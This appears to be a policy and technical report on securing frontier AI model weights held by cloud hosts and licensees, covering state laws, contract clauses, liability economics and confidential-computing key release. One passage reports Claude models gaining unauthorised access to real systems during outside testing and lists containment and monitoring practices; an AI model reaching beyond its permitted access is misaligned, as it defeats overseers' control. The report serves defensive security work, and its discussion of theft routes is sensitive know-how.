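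SB 53 becomes stricter once a developer makes a specific promise. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. The state could therefore penalise a developer whose framework required every partner to meet its security standard but who let a licensee ignore it. If the framework had left partners out, there would be no such promise to break. This gives a cautious company a reason not to mention others who hold its weights, although the penalty is small. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, one maximum penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

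California also requires much less reporting of theft than the EU does. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Stealing a model from a cloud host wouldn't by itself meet that definition if nobody had yet been hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) explains that it also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for protection of models "within the large developer's control", which might not have covered a copy in a partner's account. New York later amended the law to follow California's more closely,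 including its focus on unreleased weights. The amended law drops the phrase about control but still doesn't mention third parties that hold the weights.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is broadly similar to the other two laws. However, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditor's task is to compare the developer's conduct with its published framework, the audit may not cover licensees that the framework omits.

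None of the three laws puts its main duties on a company just for storing or running someone else's model. Microsoft is a large developer in its own right, but holding OpenAI's weights doesn't make it the developer of OpenAI's models. Under SB 53, a licensee that adapts a model becomes its developer only if it uses enough computing power itself, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that.

### The White House accord

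The main federal instrument is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". "Morally binding" is accurate, since a company that breaks the commitment faces embarrassment and political pressure but no fine.

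The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The list of companies now includes SpaceX, xAI's parent company. The December deadline is much sooner than the first Illinois audits, but an auditor hired to monitor model safety may concentrate on what models can do and how they behave, and spend little time on who holds the weights.

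Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although they host some of the most valuable closed models. Google and SpaceX signed, and both supply computing power to Anthropic, but a promise about a company's internal controls doesn't clearly cover a customer's model. The accord gives Anthropic's new auditor no right to inspect how AWS protects Claude. The auditor can do so only if AWS agrees or if Anthropic's contract already requires AWS to allow it.

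## Writing the security terms

A developer that wants a host to protect its weights has to put that duty in the contract. Most such contracts are confidential, but two cloud hosting agreements are public in redacted form, and the US Defense Department publishes the clause requiring its contractors to protect sensitive information. A developer can learn from these what to ask for and where loose wording fails.

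### What is public about real agreements

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, has filed hosting contracts with the US securities regulator. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI protects "Processed Customer Data", which means any information or files that OpenAI stores or creates in the environment it rents. This definition would cover model weights kept there, but it doesn't distinguish them from other files, such as test results. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta defines the term in nearly the same way.

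The contracts differ on when CoreWeave may access this data. Under the OpenAI contract, it may do so only if a law, court or regulator requires it, and it must give OpenAI written notice first. Under the Meta contract, it may also do so when necessary to provide its service. Copying a server's memory to diagnose a fault might therefore be allowed under the Meta wording but not the OpenAI wording.

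CoreWeave's contracts with Meta and OpenAI both measure its general security against that of other cloud companies, and each adds a separate security exhibit. CoreWeave promises Meta an environment that meets "the standards of industry practice". It promises OpenAI at least the protection it gives its own data, and security that at least meets the recognised standards for similar cloud services. Neither promise specifies which attackers CoreWeave must defend against, so it could keep both even if the whole industry fell short of the developers' public security standards.

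Under OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, a request for stricter security counts as an order for a new feature. Once the two companies agree on a price that covers CoreWeave's cost plus a margin, CoreWeave must supply the feature unless doing so is impracticable. Meta can also request new features, but CoreWeave may decline.

Some important terms are not public. CoreWeave blacked out its deadline for telling Meta about a security incident and the number of days it may wait before deleting Meta's data. Even less is known about Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. Anthropic has announced that Amazon is investing $5 billion in return and may add up to $20 billion. These figures don't show who at AWS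 is allowed to access Claude's weights, or what AWS would owe if someone stole them. Public contracts that name weights, limit who can access them and set the amount owed for losing them are hard to find.

### Whether to name attackers or controls

A holder can promise a result, such as keeping the weights safe from criminal syndicates, or it can promise specific controls, such as encryption and two-person approval.

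A promise to withstand certain attackers matches what developers like Anthropic tell the public, and it obliges the holder to improve its defences as attacks improve. But the developer can hardly prove a breach of this promise before a theft happens. Even after a theft, the holder could say it was unlucky, because RAND's levels allow for some failures. A promise to maintain specific controls is easier to check. For example, the developer can look in the log for the second approval. However, a holder can carry out every item on the list and still lose the weights through a gap that nobody thought of.

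The Defense Department combines a general requirement with a list of specific controls. Its clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires contractors to provide "adequate security", meaning protection in proportion to the probability of a loss and the harm it would do. A contractor must at least meet NIST SP 800-171, the government standard on which xAI bases its controls, and must add other measures if it reasonably decides that it needs them. It can replace a listed control with an equally effective one if the department's chief information officer agrees.

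A developer could copy this structure almost directly. The contract would name the attackers covered by the developer's own security tier, list minimum controls, and state that completing the list doesn't by itself satisfy the duty. The holder could propose substitute controls, subject to the developer's written approval. This would help with large cloud companies, which may achieve the same result in a different way.

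The list also needs a version number. The defence clause refers to whichever version of NIST SP 800-171 was in effect when the department invited bids. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation*, a notice from a cybersecurity group for defence contractors, describes a change that fixes the standard at Revision 2. Contractors then know exactly what they must do, but the requirements get older until someone amends them. For a multi-year hosting contract, a fixed list with a yearly review seems a reasonable compromise.

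### The clauses in drafting order

The wordings in this table are illustrations, and the numbers are open to negotiation.

| Clause | Loose wording | Tight wording |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as weights | The model files that the developer delivers | Those files and anything made from them, including fine-tuned, compressed and partial versions, memory dumps and backups; also any distilled model that passes an agreed threshold of ability |
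| Sites and machines | Data centres in the United States | Only the listed buildings and groups of machines, unless the developer approves another in writing |
| Keys | The holder encrypts the weights | The developer keeps the main key and releases working keys only to approved machines |
| Staff | Appropriately vetted personnel | Specified background checks, a maximum number of people, and approval by two people who don't report to each other |
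| Outbound data | Reasonable measures to prevent theft | The holder blocks all outbound traffic except to listed destinations, within a daily limit |
| Subcontractors | The holder remains responsible for its subcontractors | No subcontractor gets access until the developer approves it and it accepts the same terms |
| Changes | The holder may update its services | 60 days' notice of any change to a listed control, site, supplier or owner, with a right to object |
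| Incidents | Prompt notice of a confirmed breach | Notice within 24 hours of any suspected access or copying, and evidence kept for at least 90 days |
| Audit | The holder provides its certificates on request | The developer's assessor may inspect sites, records and controls |
| Deletion | The holder deletes the weights when the contract ends | The holder deletes every copy within 30 days of the end date or an earlier request, and lists the devices it wiped |
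| Liability | Neither side owes more than a year's fees | A separate, higher limit for theft of weights, which covers the developer's own losses |

### Definitions, sites and keys

If a contract defines weights as only the files the developer delivered, it does not cover the new file a licensee creates by fine-tuning the model. The licensee could put that file, or a compressed copy of the model, on a laptop without breaking the contract. Memory dumps are also easy to overlook. When a server crashes, it may save the contents of its memory to a file, and if the host sends that file to a chip maker for diagnosis, the chip maker may receive readable weights.

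CoreWeave's definition is broad, but it may miss a dump that CoreWeave made with its own tools. The definition covers material created in OpenAI's rented environment, and such a dump might fall outside that environment. The defence clause is safer here because it covers protected information that a contractor collects, develops or stores while carrying out the contract, as well as information the department provides.

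Distilled models are harder to define. They are trained on the original model's outputs and contain none of its weights, so a clause about copies doesn't cover them. But if the clause covered everything trained on those outputs, a licensee would have to guard a small email-sorting program as if it were the frontier model. Covering only distilled models above a capability threshold avoids this, as long as the parties agree in advance which tests measure capability.

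A clause that lets the host keep the weights in any data centre in the United States also lets it move them to a building it rents from a company with weaker security. Such a clause also makes it hard for the developer to keep the registry of locations that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. Hosts need to move work when machines fail, so the parties can approve a few spare sites at the start.

A contract can require encryption without saying who holds the key, and an administrator who has the key can still read the weights. CoreWeave's contract with Meta requires encryption "in storage and transit", which doesn't cover weights in memory while the model is running. A developer that controls the main key can withhold the working key until a machine proves what software it is running (attestation). Some machines don't support attestation, so the developer should check the holder's hardware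 before relying on a clause that requires it.

### Staff and outbound data

"Appropriately vetted" lets the holder decide what is appropriate. CoreWeave's contract with Meta requires everyone with authorised access to Meta's data to accept a duty of confidentiality, but such a duty is a weak defence against someone who intends to steal. A contract that specifies the checks and how often to repeat them is better. Some countries restrict background checks on employees, which is another reason to agree on the sites first.

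Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes a strong form of two-person approval in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access has to ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this rule to apply to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and suggested that governments require it of the cloud providers they buy from.

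However, requiring two approvals offers little protection if one approver is the other's boss, or if an executive orders both to approve, as in Habryka's scenario. The contract could require one approver to work for the developer, so that the host can't give orders to both. This would slow urgent repairs, so the contract might let the host act alone in an emergency if it tells the developer at once.

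If a contract requires only "reasonable measures" against theft, the parties may later disagree about what was reasonable. A daily limit on outbound data is clearer, but the right number depends on the holder. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 250 gigabytes when compressed. Under a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 20 days to send the full file and five to send the compressed one, which gives the holder time to notice. A small licensee could work within this limit, since a billion tokens of text take up roughly 4 gigabytes.

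A serving partner that produces 100 billion tokens a day would need to send about 400 gigabytes a day, and a limit that high would let a full compressed copy of the weights leave in a day. The clause for a busy partner therefore also has to restrict which machines can send data and where they can send it.

### Anthropic's list for outside testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, contains one of the few public lists of security duties for partners. In July the company had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a configuration error left internet access open in an outside tester's environment. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices:

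- **Isolation.** By default, run the tests in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and verify this before every evaluation.
- **Trial runs.** Have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and try to escape, under close supervision. Confirm that the test is solvable, because models tend to look for other routes when it isn't.
- **Scope.** State in every prompt what the model may and may not access, as an instruction and not as a claim about the environment.
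- **Monitoring.** Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity in real time, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

These practices cover access to a model, not custody of its weights. The testers reach Claude through an API, so the list has no rules on decryption keys, data-centre staff or deleting copies. A cloud host could follow every item and still fail to stop a technician from taking a drive that holds the weights.

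The rule about verifying isolation is still worth borrowing because it specifies when the check has to happen. A hosting contract could require the host to test its block on outbound traffic each time it loads the weights onto a new group of machines. The contract would need to say "must", since Anthropic writes that partners "should" do most of these things and "ideally" do others.

Hosting contracts also need to assign responsibility for each control, as Hurel and colleagues do for outside evaluations. They sort safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. In CoreWeave's contract, OpenAI is responsible for securing the environment it rents, and CoreWeave is responsible for the underlying systems. Either company could plausibly limit outbound data, so if the contract doesn't assign that control, each might assume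 the other has set it up.

### Subcontractors and changes

If a contract says that the holder "remains responsible" for its subcontractors, the holder may have to pay for their mistakes, but the developer gets no say in who they are or how they work. The Defense Department goes further by requiring contractors to include the whole defence clause in any subcontract that involves protected information, "without alteration, except to identify the parties". Because the clause itself contains this requirement, it reaches every tier of suppliers.

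Subcontractors take on the full set of duties, including maintaining adequate security, reporting incidents, preserving evidence and giving investigators access. They report incidents directly to the department and give the company above them the reference number. An AI developer would benefit from a similar rule, because a host might be slow to pass on bad news about a supplier it chose.

The rules are different for cloud providers. A contractor that stores protected information in a commercial cloud must ensure that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. The provider must also comply with the duties on incidents and evidence. A general baseline is easier for a cloud company that sells the same service to thousands of customers, but it isn't designed around model weights.

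The defence clause also leaves out subcontractors that don't handle protected information, such as cleaners. A developer should extend the clause to anyone who can physically reach the machines that hold the weights, perhaps with a shorter list of duties.

Some subcontractors will refuse the security terms. According to a 2018 Defense Department presentation quoted by Exostar, a company that sells compliance services, contractors must not share protected information with a subcontractor that rejects the clause. An equivalent rule for model weights is easy to write, but it works only if the developer applies it before the subcontractor has access.

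A contract also has to cover changes made after it is signed. For example, a host that switches to a new login provider may create a shared weakness that the developer never assessed. OpenAI is fairly well protected, because CoreWeave needs its written consent to change agreed technical specifications and may swap in similar equipment only if this doesn't harm security. Meta's contract entitles it only to "commercially reasonable efforts" to give notice of changes. It also classifies changes by their effect on the service, so a change that weakened security without interrupting the service might count as minor.

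### Incident notice

A holder that has to report only confirmed breaches can spend weeks investigating before it tells anyone. The defence clause requires contractors to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and its definition of a compromise includes cases where unauthorised copying "may have occurred". Contractors must also keep images of the affected systems and records of network traffic for at least 90 days, and give the department access to whatever it needs for a forensic investigation.

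A developer shouldn't copy the clause word for word, because it defines a cyber incident as something done "through the use of computer networks". That wouldn't cover a technician carrying out a drive full of weights. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is better on this point because it covers unauthorised access to confidential information "irrespective of cause". It also covers intrusions at a subcontractor's facilities.

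A deadline for notice does little to stop a theft in progress, because the thief may finish copying before the notice is due. The holder also needs permission to cut the connection before notifying the developer. Developers may hesitate to grant this because it lets a host interrupt their service. OpenAI's contract, for example, lets CoreWeave suspend service only in listed circumstances, such as a court order, planned maintenance or a request from OpenAI. A narrower right to block unusual transfers while leaving the model running would reduce this conflict.

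### Audit rights and the trouble with self-certification

If a holder only has to provide certificates, the developer depends on the holder's choice of what to certify and who checks it. The Defense Department relied on contractors' own reports for years, with poor results. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, recounts that the department's inspector general found in 2019 that companies were not consistently meeting the requirements. The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it simplified in 2024 into three levels:

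| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | Those 110, plus 24 aimed at advanced attackers | The department's own assessors, every three years |

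Contractors score themselves against NIST SP 800-171 on a scale from −203 to 110, and some of the scores have been far off. According to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026), a logistics company called LOGZONE gave itself a perfect 110, but government assessors gave it −170. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* announced a settlement of claims that the company had knowingly failed to comply. LOGZONE agreed to pay about three-quarters of the $682,193 it had received under the contracts, without any finding of liability.

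Another contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104. Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* explains that the company kept reporting this score after an outside audit put it at −142 and found 78% of the required measures missing. According to JD Supra, MORSECORP took nearly a year to correct the score, doing so three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle a case that its head of security had started. There was no sign that anyone had stolen protected information.

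These are extreme cases, but smaller errors may be common. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*, a supporter of outside assessment says government assessors often score contractors 100 to 150 points lower than the contractors thought they stood.

On 13 July 2026, however, the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, suspended the phase of CMMC that would have brought in third-party assessments from November (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). The department argued that the cost was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors still have to protect the information and assess themselves, and the government will carry out some assessments. But according to Schwabe's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, officials preparing new contracts can't require outside certification during the suspension.

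SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. The department's chief information officer wants a system that relies less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

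The argument about cost is much weaker for frontier weights. The department has about 200,000 contractors, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses, and GAO warned that there might not be enough assessors for them all. Far fewer third parties hold a developer's weights, and many of them are very large companies. The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768. Testing a data centre against RAND's SL3 would cost much more. But if a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, even a $5 million assessment would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of theft by 0.1 percentage points.

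A private developer lacks the government's main remedy for false reports, the False Claims Act. Under that law, a contractor that loses at trial typically owes three times the government's damages, and employees can bring cases themselves. A developer has to write its own penalties into the contract. It could require the holder to guarantee that its reports are accurate and to correct any error within ten days, and it could remove the holder's limit on liability for knowingly misreporting. The contract also has to give the developer the right to send in an assessor, because the holder otherwise has no duty to admit one.

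### Deletion

The term "The holder deletes the weights when the contract ends" does not cover backups, fine-tuned versions or any copy that the developer wants back sooner, and it sets no deadline for deletion. CoreWeave's contract with Meta requires deletion at the end only if Meta requests it, and allows a recovery period first. A recovery period is sensible for ordinary business data, which a customer might delete by mistake, but for weights it mainly gives a thief more time, since the developer already has the original.

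Hurel and colleagues list "access persistence" among the risks of outside evaluation, and the same problem can arise with any holder. Deleting the files isn't enough if old accounts or keys still work, because they may open a forgotten backup. The holder should close the accounts, and whoever controls the keys should destroy the keys to that holder's copies. This makes any remaining encrypted copy useless but doesn't affect unencrypted ones, so the list of wiped devices is still needed. Even a complete list can't prove that nobody made a copy beforehand.

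### Liability

A cap on liability affects whether the holder will pay for security. Suppose, with invented figures, that a control would cost a cloud host $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion, but the contract caps the host's liability at $200 million.

- **The developer's expected loss**, before any compensation, falls by 2% × $5 billion = $100 million a year.
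- **The host's expected payout** falls by 2% × $200 million = $4 million a year.

The control is well worth having, but the host declines it because it would spend $20 million to save $4 million. The host would pay for the control on its own only if the limit exceeded $1 billion, because 2% of $1 billion is $20 million. Varian's model predicts this kind of under-investment.

Alternatively, the developer could pay for the control. It would have to cover only the $16 million that the host would lose by agreeing. The control is worth $96 million to the developer, after subtracting the $4 million in expected compensation it would no longer receive. It therefore makes economic sense for the customer to pay the cost of stricter security plus a margin, as in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave. With a 20% margin, the developer would pay $24 million and still gain $72 million overall.

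Raising the limit is less effective in practice than in theory. If the developer could prove where the theft happened only half the time, the limit would have to exceed $2 billion to have the same effect. A licensee with $300 million in assets also can't pay $1 billion, even if its contract requires it. With small holders, a developer does better to pay for the controls or keep the weights to itself.

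The clause also has to cover the developer's own losses. In a contract filed for its 2025 share listing, CoreWeave agreed to protect the customer against claims that third parties bring over a security incident. This would help if the customer's users sued it. But most of the $5 billion would be the developer's lost advantage over its rivals, which isn't a third party's claim. Commercial contracts also often exclude lost profits. A well-drafted clause states that the developer can recover this loss. It may also fix the amount in advance, since the value of a stolen model would be hard to prove in court.

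Hosts will resist a very high limit, but they may accept one that applies only if they skip an agreed control. Suppose the host in the example owes at most $200 million if the control was in place and the full $5 billion if it wasn't. Skipping the control would then cost the host 3% × $5 billion, or $150 million a year in expected payouts. Installing it would cost $20 million plus 1% × $200 million, or $22 million in total, so the host has a strong reason to install it.

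## Enforcing the terms with hardware

A contract clause on encryption or staff access works only if the holder follows it. A developer can enforce some of these clauses by sending the holder encrypted weights and releasing the key only to machines verified to meet the agreed terms. If the holder changes the software without permission, it can't decrypt the weights.

Today's hardware protection works well against a host's administrators and against hackers who break into its software. It works much less well against a host willing to tamper with its own machines, because it largely relies on the host not doing so.

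### Why encryption alone isn't enough

A computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. In theory, homomorphic encryption avoids this by allowing calculations on encrypted numbers. But according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), it can require up to 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary computing. With this method, even simple image-recognition models can take minutes to give an answer.

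The practical alternative is to decrypt the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The main design for using TEEs with AI models is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which Anthropic wrote with an AI security company. They describe three properties of a TEE:

- Even the operating system can't read its memory.
- Debugging tools, which could otherwise watch or alter the program, don't work inside it.
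- It can produce a signed statement of which program it is running (attestation).

An AI model needs a TEE that covers the accelerator as well as the main processor. The accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), does most of the calculation and keeps the weights in its own memory, where they would be exposed if the TEE covered only the main processor.

### How a machine gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* follow roughly the same steps:

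1. **The developer encrypts the weights.** It usually locks the file with one key and then locks that key with a second one, which stays inside a key service. The host can keep the encrypted file in ordinary storage.
2. **The developer approves a program to load and run the model.** It records the program's measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. **The host starts its machines in protected mode.** The main processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the host's software never has. The GPU starts in its own protected mode, and the two set up an encrypted link.
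4. **The key service sends a challenge**, a random number that it uses only once. The hardware signs a reply containing that number, the measurements of the software and the state of the GPU. The reply also includes a temporary public key, whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
5. **The key service checks the reply.** It traces the signature back to the chip's manufacturer and compares the measurements with the approved list. NVIDIA's version also refuses out-of-date replies, unexpected firmware (the chip's built-in software) and machines with a security feature switched off.
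6. **The key service releases the key**, locked with the temporary public key so that only that TEE can open it. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts serving users.

Suppose a licensee's engineer wants a tool that saves the approved program's memory to disk after a crash. Adding the tool to the program changes the program's measurement, so the key service will not release the key the next time the program starts. A tool installed outside the TEE can save only encrypted memory. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply, and because of the temporary key, anyone who forwards another machine's reply receives a key they can't decrypt.

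The check happens only when a machine requests the key. A running machine already has the weights in memory, so it can keep using them after the developer removes its program from the approved list. To cut off a running machine, the developer therefore needs authorisation that expires and a program that stops when it does.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service. Such a log records which machines have received the key and when, so it would give the developer much of the registry that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. They also suggest keeping the key service offline for particularly risky models, except when a machine needs to load the weights.

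### Who runs the key service

A host that controls the key service can get around the whole arrangement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own key service, in an account the developer rents | Easiest to set up; often has built-in support for attestation | The host can reach it physically and over the network |
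| The developer's own machine | The host can't change the rules for releasing keys | The developer has to build it securely and connect it over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, particularly if the TEE has no permanent storage |

With the easiest option, a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can also edit the rules and give themselves permission to decrypt the weights, without any involvement from the host. Restricting who can edit the rules therefore matters as much as restricting who can use the key.

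According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require a key service inside the TEE. The contract should state where the key service runs, because "the developer controls the keys" could describe a service inside or outside the TEE.

### Other gaps in the design

The approved program can read the weights, so a flaw in it can leak them. Whoever builds the program could also hide code in it that sends the weights out. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which the developer and the host each build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise removing outside code the program doesn't need, since any of it could give an attacker a way in.

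If the developer fixes a security flaw in a new version but leaves the old version on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The developer has to remove the old version promptly, but can't do so safely until the host has moved its machines to the new one.

Encrypting the weights for a host does little good if a readable copy remains elsewhere, such as on the servers that trained the model. Stolen encrypted weights are also a risk, because a thief can store them until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption.

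The choice of accelerator matters most for a company like Anthropic, which uses NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1, early 2026) found from public documents that only NVIDIA offered confidential computing on the accelerator itself. A Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet have it. AWS could check a machine's software before decrypting the weights, but as far as public documents showed, its Trainium chips did not encrypt their own memory.

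For accelerators without their own protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback that attaches the accelerator to the main processor's TEE. They warn that this is "not airtight", partly because data travels between the two chips unencrypted. The H100, NVIDIA's first GPU with its own protection, protects its memory with access rules but does not encrypt it, according to elsiejang1. The newer Blackwell generation adds encryption for traffic between GPUs, which matters for models too large to fit on one.

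The design paper only partly supports Habryka, who cited it as evidence that ordinary data centres are inadequate. In it, Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that AWS, Google and Microsoft have products that provide "some of the guarantees" a developer needs, but they did not inspect any data centre or describe how Anthropic runs Claude.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

If each developer wrote its own rules for releasing keys, a holder with models from several developers would have to support several systems. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for such rules. It is still a preview for software developers.

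A manifest is a signed file that accompanies the weights. As OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, it contains:

- the identity of the exact weights it covers
- the measurements of the software allowed to run them
- the evidence a machine has to supply, such as attestation from its GPU
- signatures from the company that built the model and from the custodian, which runs the key service.

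The manifest also requires the software to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If renewal fails, the software must stop serving users and wipe its key. This stops a running machine from continuing after the developer has withdrawn approval, provided that the program actually wipes the key. Siddique cautions that a change of status in the standard's Python code doesn't prove that the key has been erased from memory.

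He also ran a small demonstration. The key service released the key for a request with the approved measurement. He then changed the measurement, as if someone had modified the software, but left the manifest unchanged. The service refused the second request because the new measurement wasn't on the accepted list.

The demonstration tested only the decision rule. It used made-up attestation and a placeholder key, with no model weights and no TEE. The standard's public test suite has similar limits. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the suite's 91 tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check on GPUs. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence, but a developer would still need to test the machines that the holder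 of its weights plans to use.

The standard doesn't settle who should be the custodian. If a licensee runs the key service, the licensee could still take the key, even though its signature on the manifest shows that it agreed to the rules. A developer that wants protection from the licensee has to run the key service itself or choose a third party it trusts more.

### Which contract duties hardware can take over

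| Contract duty | What hardware can do | What the contract still has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights and control the keys | Nearly all of it, if the host can't reach the key service | Who runs the key service and where |
| Get approval for changes | Deny the key to unapproved software | Changes of site, supplier or owner |
| Limit outbound data | Restrict the weights to a program with no way to export them | Network limits, in case the program has a flaw |
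| Restrict staff access | Stop administrators from reading the weights when they log in | Vetting of anyone who can open a server |
| Keep the weights at agreed sites | Accept only chips on a list | Where those chips are and who guards them |
| Delete the weights | Make encrypted copies useless once every copy of the key is gone | Readable copies that someone has already made |
| Keep the service running | Nothing | All of it, including failures of the key service |
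| Report incidents and pay for losses | Supply a log of key requests | Everything else |

Hardware is most useful for enforcing duties that the developer could otherwise check only by reading the holder's logs. If a contract bans unapproved software, the developer might not learn of a breach until an audit months later. With attestation, unapproved software doesn't get the key needed to decrypt the weights.

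The holder remains responsible for almost all physical security. A chip can prove that it is genuine, but its signature doesn't show whether it is in a guarded data centre or an unsecured building. The developer can refuse chips that the holder did not register in advance, and then send an inspector to confirm that the registered chips are in the right building.

The contract still needs rules on staff, but they can cover fewer people. A remote administrator who can't read the TEE's memory may not need the strictest vetting, but a technician who replaces memory modules does, even without a password for any system that handles the weights.

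Hardware protection can make the model less available. The host can still switch off a protected machine at any time, and if the developer's key service fails, machines that restart can't load the model. The host also can't install an urgent security fix in the approved program until the developer has approved the new measurement, so the contract should give the developer a deadline, perhaps 24 hours for a serious flaw. Sites with no outside connection need a different arrangement, such as keys that work for a limited time.

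### What the protection costs

Early estimates of the slowdown varied widely, and recent measurements still do:

| Study | Hardware | Cost of protected mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues (2025) | NVIDIA H100 | 4–8% less output |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | One NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud | Ordinary mode produced 18–21% more output |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026) | NVIDIA B200, well configured | About 1–3% less output |
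| Asad and Grunseid (2026) | NVIDIA B200, standard software | 30–40% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026) | Eight NVIDIA B200s, training | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid (2026) best explain the range in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same models on the same server with protection on and off, and found that protection hardly slowed the GPU's calculations. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU came from communication. Each command the main processor sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on.

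In one test, standard software sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens. At 12 microseconds of delay per command, this should add about 2.2 milliseconds per round. The measured time rose by 2.3 milliseconds, from 4.5 to 6.8, and output fell by a third. Bundling the commands avoids most of this slowdown. In a simplified test, it cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Models that run on several GPUs have a second slowdown, because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they send one another. Better software can avoid only some of this delay, so training, which involves a lot of communication between GPUs, slows by more than 10%. Loading the weights also takes 15 to 19 times longer, but they are loaded only when a machine starts.

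Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the protection was secure without testing it. NVIDIA has reported similarly low overhead for well-configured systems.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) got less encouraging results on an older GPU, with users waiting 22–28% longer for the first token. They advise reserving 15–25% extra capacity at first and then measuring how much a particular model needs. They had switched off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a machine, so a fully secured system might perform differently.

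The range is wide enough to change whether protected mode is worth using. Suppose that protected mode reduces the expected loss from theft by $100 million a year, like the control in the liability example, and that the machines serving the model cost $1 billion a year. Protected mode is clearly worthwhile if it requires 3% more machines, at a cost of $30 million a year, but not if it requires 20% more, at a cost of $200 million. A developer that asks for protected mode should therefore ask who will tune the software.

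### When the host is the attacker

Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated commercial TEEs from Intel and AMD. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on reducing this risk, describes two practical attacks from 2025 that extracted secrets from protected memory. Both exploited a weakness in how current processors encrypt memory. Fixing it requires a change to the hardware, so a host can't fix its existing machines with a software update.

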